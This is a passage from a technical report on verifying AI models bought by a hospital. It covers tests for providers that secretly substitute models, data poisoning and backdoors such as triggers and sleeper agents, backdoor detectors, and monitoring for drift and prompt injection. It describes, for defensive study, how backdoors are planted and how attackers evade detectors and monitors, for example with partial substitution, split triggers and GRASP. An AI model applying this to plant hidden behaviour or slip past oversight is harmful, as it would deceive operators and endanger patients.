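where *S* is the average count for pairs of answers to the same question. Suppose two reference answers agree at 6 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the interface at 9, and one of each at 6. Then *D* = 6 + 9 − 12 = 3, because the interface gives less varied answers than the reference. With identical models, *D* would be close to zero. To judge whether 3 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often chance produces a value at least as high.

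In simulations with about 250 answers from each source, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial interfaces to four of Meta's Llama models, from nine providers, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, when chance alone should have produced fewer than one. Each test cost less than a dollar.

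Those 11 results don't prove that anyone cheated, since a provider might have compressed the weights to save memory or handled a setting incorrectly. But some of the differences were large. One provider's version of a Llama model was about as different from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

A provider could avoid detection by substituting the model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a compressed model into the genuine ones, the same test did no better than chance. They also found that asking a model for its name is a poor check, because a system prompt can change the answer. Standard benchmark questions are also weak evidence, since a provider can recognise them and send them to the genuine model.

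#### Three audits from 2026

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three services, 24 interfaces in all. To identify the models, they used a fingerprinting tool that sends selected questions and compares the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 interfaces, the closest match was not the advertised model.

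Zhang and colleagues also ran the tool on six interfaces of their own, three that served the advertised model and three that served a substitute. The tool wrongly flagged the genuine ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches. But two services appeared to be serving a larger model than the one they advertised, GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini in one case and GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini in the other. A reseller probably wouldn't do this to save money, so those cases could be routing mistakes or errors by the tool.

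Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash also show that a matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the same performance. The fingerprint was correct at all three services, so a hospital that relied on it would have accepted them all. But accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% on Google's own interface to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a company preprint, describes a test for partial substitution. Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. These differences tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. The test finds the temperature that best fits the whole set of answers, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely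 at that temperature and flags the interface if there are too many. In one of the four test conditions, the limit was 7 out of 200.

On 26 interfaces that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, their test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9%. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests and less than $0.16 in fees. A version of Gao's test, which they had adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried. The remaining weakness is in detecting closely related models. When the substitute was one deployment of the advertised model's previous release, the test never detected it more than 7% of the time on long answers, even when that release produced a quarter of them.

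Mei and colleagues consider compressed weights a legitimate way to serve a model, so they designed their test to let compressed copies pass. Under the stricter definition of serving integrity, an unapproved compressed copy is a failure. In 79% to 99% of trials, the test also flagged a provider that added its own system prompt. The researchers treated this provider as a special case, but a hospital that had approved a particular prompt would want to know about the addition. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as the approved configuration before choosing a test.

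API-TAIL and the earlier *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) both need a copy of the advertised model's weights, so neither works for most proprietary models. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs only an official interface to compare with. It repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number from a list. Models differ in which answers they give most often, and these patterns act as a fingerprint. With five questions and 250 requests, estimated to cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, the test detected complete substitution at high rates across 240 pairs of models. But changes in settings could also trigger it, and a reseller that recognised the questions could evade it by passing them to the real model.

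A positive result is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a provider substituted a model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers substitute models, and a test detects 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest providers. It will flag 35 dishonest providers and about 48 honest ones.

#### Detecting a change over time

A customer who only wants to know whether the model has changed can compare its new answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which the tester doesn't need to know which model was there at the start. This method suits silent updates, where the hospital was satisfied with version 1 and wants to know when it is replaced.

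Some interfaces return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. These are more sensitive than the text to small changes in the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports changes from the second half of 2025, including one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure and three in a DeepSeek model on Fireworks. In another case, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer. A provider can stop this tracking by no longer returning the probabilities.

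### What the standards require

EN 304 223 covers more of these checks than any other standard discussed so far. ETSI numbers its provisions, so a buyer can cite them in a contract.

| Check | What EN 304 223 contains |
|---|---|
| Publishing hashes | Required of developers for model components they make available to others (5.2.4-1.2) |
| Signing models | No specific provision |
| Comparing hashes before loading | No specific provision, but organisations must have processes and tools to authenticate their assets (5.2.1-2) |
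| Logging changes to prompts and configuration | Recommended (5.2.4-3), but developers must keep an audit trail that covers the management of models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3) |
| Attestation of a running model | No specific provision |
| Testing for substitution | No specific provision, but organisations must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3) |

ETSI says the published hashes are meant to let others verify that the components are authentic. A hash alone can't do this if it comes from the same server as the file. A supplier could meet the requirement by posting hashes on a web page that an intruder can edit, so the hospital should also ask for a signature. The requirement also doesn't help a hospital that uses the classifier only through an interface, because the supplier hasn't made any components available to it.

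The two provisions on prompts are hard to reconcile. If someone deletes a sentence from the system prompt, 5.2.4-3 only recommends that the developer log the change. But 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail of how the developer manages prompts, and a trail that omitted changes would be of little use. A strict auditor could reasonably insist on the log, though others could accept a description of the process.

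ETSI has also published TS 104 033, a Technical Specification for the computing platforms that host AI, such as data centres. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* lists secure boot, integrity verification, confidential computing and a "Model Bill of Materials" among its contents. With secure boot, each piece of software checks the next before starting it. This makes it harder to start a machine with altered system software, but it doesn't show a remote customer which model is running. The bill of materials provides verifiable records of how a model was developed and trained. The specification applies to the platform, so a hospital would still need a contract that gives it access to these records.

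The public descriptions of the ISO/IEC standards covered so far mention no requirement to sign model weights, verify them before loading, attest to a running model or test an interface for model substitution, though the full texts could contain relevant provisions. ISO/IEC 5962, published in 2021, defines a format for bills of materials but doesn't oblige anyone to supply one. It is based on a version of SPDX from before SPDX added fields for AI.

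If a supplier adds model signing to its Statement of Applicability, an ISO/IEC 27001 audit would cover the supplier's signing but not whether the hospital verifies the signatures. A hospital that doesn't verify them could still load a swapped file.

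## Checking how a model was trained and whether behaviour was planted in it

A hospital that verifies every signature can still load a model with a backdoor, because the supplier may have unknowingly signed poisoned weights. Checking for a backdoor requires examining the supplier's training records or the model itself. Some detectors find many of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them, but no known check can show that a model has none.

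### How poisoned data becomes a backdoor

Suppose an attacker at the labelling firm takes 200 X-rays of collapsed lungs, adds a small white square to the corner of each and labels them "no collapsed lung". During training, the program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The lungs in these 200 images look like thousands of others that have the opposite label, so the program can't fit them by changing how the classifier reads lungs. The white square appears in all 200 images and none of the other 199,800, so the easiest way to reduce the error is to let the square override everything else in the image. An ordinary accuracy test misses this backdoor because its images contain no white squares.

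*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) also explains that when a large network has a simple task, a backdoor can occupy weights that the task hardly needs. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid teams to find backdoors in models. A classifier with 25 million weights that makes a single yes-or-no decision probably has plenty of room for a backdoor.

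A backdoor can also come from the public model a supplier starts from, because the supplier's training may not remove it. Someone who can write to the weights file needs hardly any data to plant one. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which edits a language model's weights directly, using 15 ordinary examples and poisoned versions of them. The trigger's success rate was often close to 100%, and the model's ordinary performance barely changed.

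### How many poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can poison a language model by publishing web pages that developers then collect for training. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the text. Each document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several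 hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers then had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the outputs. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack didn't work with 100.

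For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the tokens, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held for other attacks. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. It learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The trigger worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

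These results have several limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether subtler ones need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Many current models have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. The attacker's documents went straight into the training text, whereas a real developer might have filtered some out.

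The number 250 doesn't carry over to an X-ray classifier, which is a different type of model trained on different data. But the study is a good reason to distrust limits set as percentages. A supplier might limit any one labelling firm to 5% of its 200,000 labels and feel safe, but a dishonest firm could still poison 10,000 X-rays.

### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of random inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

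*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester who tries 10,000 random X-rays and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the classifier fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such images. With 100,000 X-rays and still no failures, the limit would fall to about 0.003%.

Passing a test on 10,000 random X-rays is almost no evidence against a backdoor. Suppose a white square in the corner triggers the backdoor, and one ordinary X-ray in 10 million happens to have one. The test has a 0.1% chance of including such an X-ray, so the poisoned classifier would pass 99.9% of the time. The tester would need about 30 million X-rays to be 95% sure of including a white square.

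Guessing the trigger doesn't work well either. If the trigger for a language model is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10^14 possibilities. At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take about four years. For five words it would take about 10 billion years.

Testing a phrase close to the trigger may not reveal the planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled their trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. Image triggers can require less precision, since a slightly different square may also work, and some of the detectors below use this.

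### Records of training data

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from and when. They are most useful after somebody has discovered an attack. Suppose a researcher reports that someone planted a trigger on 300 web pages between March and June. A developer that recorded the address and collection date of every page can quickly check whether it collected any of them in those months. Without these records, it may have to search the whole training text, if it still has the text.

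Web pages change, so an address and a date may not identify which version the developer collected, but a copy or a hash of each page would. For the X-rays, the supplier should record who labelled each image and when. If one radiologist's labels turn out to be wrong, the supplier can relabel those images and retrain without checking all 200,000.

Records don't reveal an attack that nobody has reported, because a poisoned page has a genuine address like any other. Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to help either. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents. A team that read 100,000 of them would have about a 9% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

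An automatic filter can scan every training document and would probably catch those that end in several hundred random tokens, but it may do worse against fluent text. Souly and colleagues cite research in which models learned secret responses that appeared nowhere in their training data, so searching the data for those responses would have found nothing.

### Statistics of the weights

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually gets neither the training data nor full records of it. TrojAI was designed for this situation. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights, and planted backdoors in about half of them. The teams building detectors got some of the models to practise on, and NIST tested the detectors on others that it kept secret.

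One family of detectors computes statistics of the weights in each layer, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, without running the model. A second program, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, uses these statistics to give the new model a suspicion score.

A simpler version looks only at the last layer, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. A backdoor that forces one answer for any image tends to leave unusually large weights in that answer's row. Suppose a classifier chooses between ten diagnoses, and the row totals range from 4 to 5 for nine of them but reach 9 for "healthy". Dixon's test for outliers divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values, which gives (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8. With ten ordinary values, the result would exceed about 0.47 only 5% of the time, so the "healthy" row is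 worth checking for a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report most results as AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors based on statistics of the weights reached 0.99 in two rounds on models that detect malware, but only 0.72 in a third. They reached 0.95 on a set of language-processing models and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images.

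Checking weight statistics is fast, often taking minutes for a whole round of models. But it works less well on larger networks, where many small changes can add up to a backdoor without any of them standing out. The detector also has to be trained on many similar models, some clean and some with known backdoors, which a hospital that owns one X-ray classifier doesn't have. Detection is easier if the supplier fine-tuned a public model that the hospital trusts, because the detector can subtract the public weights and look for oddities in the difference.

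A high score gives the hospital reason to suspect the model, but it doesn't prove that behaviour was planted or provide a trigger to show the supplier. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector uses can also try to keep them normal.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. The tester takes, say, 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs and looks for a single small pattern *t* that hides the collapse in all of them. In one common form, a program starts with a random pattern and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce

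(average of *f*(*x* with *t*, *w*) over the 100 X-rays) + *λ* × (size of *t*),

where *f* is the classifier's score, *w* its weights, and *λ* determines how strongly the search favours small patterns. If a tiny square drives nearly all 100 scores to zero, the classifier probably has a backdoor. The tester can then demonstrate it to the supplier by adding the square to other X-rays.

The main difficulty is that clean models also have such weaknesses. Reese and colleagues note that in object detection, a suitable patch can fool a clean model more than half of the time. Triggers reconstructed from backdoored models are often imperfect and may work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rates for clean and backdoored models overlap. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from models that made a lot of mistakes.

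The programme used the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that closely resemble backdoors but arise without anyone planting them. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. The X-ray classifier could similarly learn to identify a collapsed lung by the chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. Trigger inversion might then show that adding a drawing of a tube raises the score of any image. This wouldn't count against training integrity, because nobody planted the behaviour, but it would still be a failure of behavioural integrity, because the classifier may miss the untreated patients who need attention most.

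Ex-Ray, a detector in TrojAI, separates natural features from planted ones by comparing a suspected trigger with the normal differences between two classes. If the trigger mostly reproduces those differences, the detector treats it as natural. For example, drawing a cat's ears on a picture of a dog might make a model label it a cat. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

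Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's rounds. The trigger inversion tool ODSCAN reached an AUC of 0.93 on the object detectors for which weight statistics had reached 0.75. But results depended heavily on the implementation. Three teams using trigger inversion on one set of image classifiers scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93.

The searches can take a lot of computing. Existing tools took 50 hours on average to scan one object detector, while the rules of that round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising parts of the search early.

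Attackers can also counter trigger inversion. One method, GRASP, changes how sharply the model reacts near the trigger, so that a search that adjusts pixels step by step no longer finds it. Another attack splits the trigger between two kinds of input. If a single model read both the X-ray and the referral letter, for example, the backdoor might need both a white square in the image and a certain phrase in the letter. On a public set of such models, defences that searched only one kind of input had an AUC of about 0.6, while a tool that searched both together reached 0.92.

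#### From AUC to false alarms

The threshold the tester sets affects how many backdoors a detector will find and how many clean models it will flag, so a hospital can't work out either rate from AUC alone. The table gives estimates of these rates for three of TrojAI's results. The estimates are only a rough guide because they are based on the assumption that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width.

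| Result in TrojAI | AUC | Backdoors found with 5% false alarms | Backdoors found with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics, object detectors | 0.75 | 25% | 9% |
| Trigger inversion, the same object detectors | 0.93 | 67% | 41% |
| Weight statistics, malware detectors (first round) | 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

Backdoors were also much more common in TrojAI than they are likely to be among models on sale. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on sale have one. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 and a 5% false-positive rate would find about 7 of the 10, but it would also flag about 500 clean models. That may be acceptable if a specialist can spend a day examining each flagged model, but not if the hospital rejects them all.

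### Scanning language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because words, unlike pixels, can't change gradually. BAIT, the most successful scanner in TrojAI's language model rounds, avoids this problem by searching for the planted response instead of the trigger.

Suppose an attacker has trained the hospital's report-writing model to end its report with "No follow-up is needed for this patient" whenever a secret phrase appears. The poisoned examples also trained the model to predict each word of that sentence from the one before, and this connection remains partly active without the secret phrase. BAIT adds a possible first token to each of several harmless prompts and checks how strongly the model predicts the tokens that follow, repeating this for every token in the vocabulary. If one starting token leads to the same continuation with very high probability across many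 unrelated prompts, BAIT reports a backdoor and the suspicious sentence.

Its developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods adapted to the task. Three of the models were from OpenAI, and the developers had fine-tuned them through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights.

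BAIT also had an AUC of 1.00 in a TrojAI round, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six of those were clean and BAIT flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Another detector, which looks for sequences that a model has memorised unusually well, also scored 1.00 on these models.

Reese and colleagues report perfect scores but still call large language models "an unsolved security challenge". The scores were probably perfect because each test backdoor produced a fixed sentence, which made it easy for this kind of scanner to find. An attacker could instead make the model leave out recommendations for follow-up, with different wording each time, and BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find. Researchers have also planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, instead of particular words.

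### Probing activations

When a model processes an input, each layer passes on a set of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to tell from these numbers whether something unusual is happening. A tester might record the activations for 300 ordinary X-rays, then check whether a new X-ray produces a clearly different pattern.

SRI, one of the TrojAI teams, trained a network to compare activations in this way, using 300 reference images. The network could reject a suspicious image or correct the activations so that the model gave the right answer. NIST measured such defences by "fidelity", the fraction of successful attacks that the defence prevents multiplied by the fraction of ordinary accuracy that remains. Rejecting images gave a fidelity of 0.79, and correcting activations gave 0.94.

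Results for language models are also encouraging. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic researchers (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on a few pairs of sentences unrelated to the trigger. The probes predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and they warned that other unwanted behaviour might not show up so clearly.

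Probes usually need the triggering input to detect planted behaviour. The hospital doesn't have that input before purchase, so probes are more promising for detection during use.

Detection also doesn't settle what to do with a suspect model. In a December 2024 excerpt from the leaderboard for repairing language models, the best entry had a fidelity of only 0.52. A repair would get that score if, for example, it preserved 98% of ordinary performance but the trigger still worked 47% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. If the hospital has good evidence of a backdoor, it should ask for a model retrained on clean data from a clean starting model.

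### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a company training a model can plant backdoors that are impossible to detect in practice. They gave two constructions, which protect the backdoor against different kinds of inspection.

One method works with any classifier and hides the backdoor from anyone who can only submit inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a calculation that checks whether certain details of the image, such as the least significant brightness bits of 512 chosen pixels, form a valid digital signature of the rest of the image. If they do, the model reverses its answer. The attacker has the private key and can sign any X-ray with changes too faint to see. Nobody else can produce a valid signature or, therefore, find an input on which the backdoored model and the honest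 one differ. The method assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking also depends on.

Someone who can read the model's calculation can find this backdoor, because the calculation includes the part that checks signatures. Reese and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors built into a model's structure. Most models follow a published design, so a buyer can compare the model with that design and ask about any extra parts.

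The other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple types of model in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker picks the "random" numbers so that they leave a secret way to change any answer, and then trains the model honestly. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one of the two types, the problem is related to lattices, which some new encryption methods also use.

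The theorem rules out a universal backdoor test. No supplier could honestly meet a standard that required them to prove, by examining the finished model alone, that the model contains no backdoor of any kind. This would be true even if a detector had a perfect record in TrojAI.

But the theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. An attacker at the labelling firm can change labels but can't choose the supplier's random numbers or add a signature check to the model. The backdoors this attacker can plant resemble those in TrojAI, many of which detectors found. The proof that a backdoor can withstand full inspection also doesn't cover the deep networks behind most current image classifiers and language models, though a similar attack on them may exist.

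The limits also apply only to inspecting a finished model, not to supervising its training. If the supplier and the hospital each contribute half of the starting value for the random number generator, the supplier can't choose the numbers freely. The hospital would still need evidence that the supplier used those numbers, for instance from an attested training run or an auditor who repeats part of the training. This would be unusual and expensive for one X-ray classifier, but it may be reasonable for a model that thousands of hospitals use.

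### What the standards require

EN 304 223 contains requirements on training integrity, and the draft prEN 18282 has a subclause on testing for poisoning.

| Provision | Content | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, 5.2.4-2 | Developers must document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it | None; it concerns records | None |
| EN 304 223, 5.2.3-3 | Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use | None | None |
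| EN 304 223, 5.2.5-1 | Developers must test models as part of a security assessment before release | None | None |
| EN 304 223, 5.4.1-2 | Developers should repeat security testing after major updates | None | None |
| prEN 18282, 11.4 and 11.9 | Testing of resistance to poisoning; acceptance criteria | Not in the free sample | Not in the free sample |

In provision 5.2.4-2, on public training data, ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Recommendation 5.2.4-2.1 says the record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. An auditor can check this easily. But 5.2.4-2 covers only public data, and the supplier's X-rays came from a dozen hospitals under private agreements. For the X-rays, 5.2.4-1.1 only recommends documenting the sources, although the general requirement for an audit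 trail of datasets would still apply.

Rerunning evaluations can miss a backdoor. If the hospital repeats the supplier's accuracy test on the classifier with the white-square backdoor, the classifier will still find the advertised 96% of collapsed lungs, and the hospital will meet 5.2.3-3 without noticing anything wrong. ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations to rerun, so the hospital could include a backdoor scan but doesn't have to.

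CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), may be more specific, but its subclause 11.4 takes up less than a page. That is hardly enough to set out a procedure like those in TrojAI, with a set of test models, a threshold and a permitted rate of false alarms.

Its title, "Poisoning resistance testing", could also mean two things. The supplier might have to scan the finished classifier for signs of poisoning. Or it might have to poison a copy of its own data, for example by adding white squares to 200 X-rays, and see whether its data checks catch them and whether a backdoor forms. The second test measures how well the supplier's process would withstand an attack, but it doesn't show whether the model on sale has already been poisoned. A supplier could pass either test and fail the other, so a good standard would distinguish between them.

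TS 104 216, the companion document to EN 304 223, may still provide a method for that standard. Until then, a hospital that wants a backdoor check has to specify one in its contract. It could follow TrojAI and test the detector before relying on it. The supplier would train 20 clean copies of the classifier and 20 with different backdoors, and an independent tester would run the detector on all 40 without knowing which had backdoors. If the detector found 15 of the backdoors and flagged one clean copy, the hospital would have some idea of how far to trust a clean result on the real classifier, at least for backdoors like those 20.

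## Monitoring a model's behaviour in use

Runtime monitoring means recording and analysing what a model receives, produces and does while in use. It can reveal attacks that arrive as inputs, such as adversarial examples and prompt injection, as well as accidental faults. A hospital that found no backdoor in an X-ray classifier before buying it may still detect one this way, because an attacker gains nothing from the backdoor until someone submits an X-ray with the trigger, and that X-ray passes through the hospital's own systems.

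People use "monitoring" for at least four activities:

| Activity | What the operator records | Point of comparison | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging events | Requests, results, errors, changes of settings, interventions by staff | None at the time; an investigator can later compare entries with the approved version and settings | Only a failure to record |
| Detecting drift | Summaries of inputs, outputs and mistakes | The same summaries from testing or an earlier period | A difference too large to be chance |
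| Detecting attacks in inputs | Each input, and sometimes the model's activations | Known attacks, or the normal range of inputs | A suspicion score above a threshold |
| Checking outputs and actions | Each output, and each action on another system | A written list of what the operator has approved | Anything outside the list |

If a contract requires only "monitoring", the supplier could meet it by keeping a log that nobody opens, so the hospital should name the activities it wants.

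### Logging events

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which CEN-CENELEC circulated for comment in November 2025, lists the usual parts of a log entry: the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data and a level of severity. An entry for the X-ray classifier might record that version 1, with a threshold of 0.6, gave image 48213 a score of 0.41 at 14:32:07.

Entries like this are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and discovers that someone raised the threshold from 0.6 to 0.95 for three days in March. It can have a radiologist reread only the X-rays from those days that scored between 0.6 and 0.95. If the log omitted the scores, the radiologist would have to reread all 600.

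The operator has to decide in advance what to record, but the draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what will be needed until the system is running. For example, a hospital that logged every score but not the make of scanner couldn't tell that version 2 of the classifier does badly on images from portable scanners. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. A night without X-rays from the emergency department would be such an event, and might mean that a connection has failed.

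An intruder who can change the threshold may also be able to delete the log entry that records the change. The hospital can send a copy of each entry to a computer where its technicians can't edit it, and include in each entry the hash of the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. Even an intact log contains only what the serving software reported about itself, whereas attestation provides signed evidence about that software.

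### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or accuracy after training. The hospital's new scanners caused both. Drift in inputs is easier to detect because you can do so without knowing the correct diagnosis.

One common statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scoring models. The operator sorts inputs into groups and computes

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*),

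where *p* is a group's share of the inputs in the reference period, *q* is its share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose the hospital sorts its X-rays by average brightness:

| Brightness | Share during testing (*p*) | Share this month (*q*) | (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Bright | 25% | 45% | 0.118 |

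The total is 0.26. A common rule of thumb is to treat values below 0.1 as unimportant and to investigate values above 0.25, so the hospital should investigate this one.

The rule of thumb ignores the number of inputs, so it can mislead. If the hospital computed the index daily for a single scanner that takes 50 X-rays a day, using ten brightness groups, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.2. The hospital would do better to use fewer groups or wait for more images. It should also keep the reference period fixed. If it always compared each month with the one before, brightness could creep up for two years without any single comparison looking unusual.

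A high index doesn't show that the classifier is doing worse, since it may work just as well on brighter images. The hospital needs the radiologists' findings to measure the classifier's performance. With 300 collapsed lungs a month and a detection rate of 95%, the classifier will miss about 15. If the hospital sets the alarm at 23 misses, the alarm will go off by chance in about 3% of months, or roughly once in three years. If the detection rate fell to 90%, the alarm would go off within a month more than nine times out of ten. This check is delayed because the hospital has to wait for the radiologists to read the X-rays.

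Outputs can also drift, and monitoring them is often the fastest check. Suppose the classifier normally moves about 20 of the day's 200 X-rays to the top of the queue. If someone raises the threshold and the number falls to 4, a drop of almost four standard deviations, the hospital could notice the same evening without knowing the cause.

All of these statistics are averages or totals, so they hardly change in response to rare events, such as an attacker using a backdoor on one X-ray a week.

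### Detecting attacks in inputs

To find individual attacks, the operator has to examine every input. A simple rule can catch some attacks, such as white text on a white background in a referral letter, which rarely has an innocent explanation. For other attacks, a detector gives each input a suspicion score based on its resemblance to known attacks, or on how far the input or the model's activations fall outside the normal range. The operator then picks a threshold for the score.

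#### A million requests a day

Monitoring is usually difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose the supplier's report-writing model serves many hospitals and receives a million requests a day, ten of which are attempts at prompt injection. A detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary requests. Each day it will catch nine or ten attacks but also flag about 10,000 ordinary requests, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

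If an analyst needs two minutes for each alarm, reading them all would take 333 hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. The analysts would probably stop reading carefully long before they reached a real attack. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for even half of the alarms to be real.

A second detector with the same error rates can help if it examines only the flagged requests. About 100 false alarms and nine attacks would then remain, which one or two people could handle. These figures hold only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and both may well flag the same unusual but honest letter.

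Grouping alarms by account may work better. Suppose 10,000 accounts each send 100 requests a day, and all ten attacks come from one account. An ordinary account will have one false alarm a day on average, while the attacker's will have about ten alarms. If the supplier investigates only accounts with at least eight, it will almost certainly find the attacker and will investigate an innocent account about once every twelve days. This advantage disappears if the attacker uses ten accounts or needs only one request to succeed. A hospital whose letters all have an odd layout could also trigger the alarm every day.

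#### Measured performance

Published results for detectors rarely show how many alarms an operator would face. SRI's defence from the TrojAI programme had a fidelity of 0.94, a score that combines protection from attacks with ordinary accuracy. That score could mean that 6% of the attacks succeeded and ordinary images were unaffected, or that no attack succeeded but 6% of the correct answers on ordinary images became wrong. In the second case, a system that processed a million images a day, ten of them attacks, would make up to 60,000 new mistakes a day while preventing those ten attacks.

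AUC has a similar weakness. Anthropic's probes for backdoored language models had an AUC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of exactly 0.99 would find only about 16% of attacks when its threshold is set for a false alarm rate of 0.001%. In the example, it would find one or two of the ten attacks and raise ten false alarms. The bell curve assumption is least reliable at such extremes, so the real detection rate could be much higher or lower.

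An operator can measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic quite easily. If a detector raises no alarms on 300,000 ordinary requests, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%. The supplier receives that many requests in about seven hours. The detection rate is much harder to measure because real attacks are rare. Testers have to write artificial attacks, and the result holds only for attacks similar to the ones they wrote.

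Tests for a substituted model have the same problem when a customer runs them continuously. API-TAIL's false alarm rate of up to 6.9% is acceptable for a single audit, but a customer who ran the test every day could get about two false alarms a month.

### Keeping outputs and actions within approved limits

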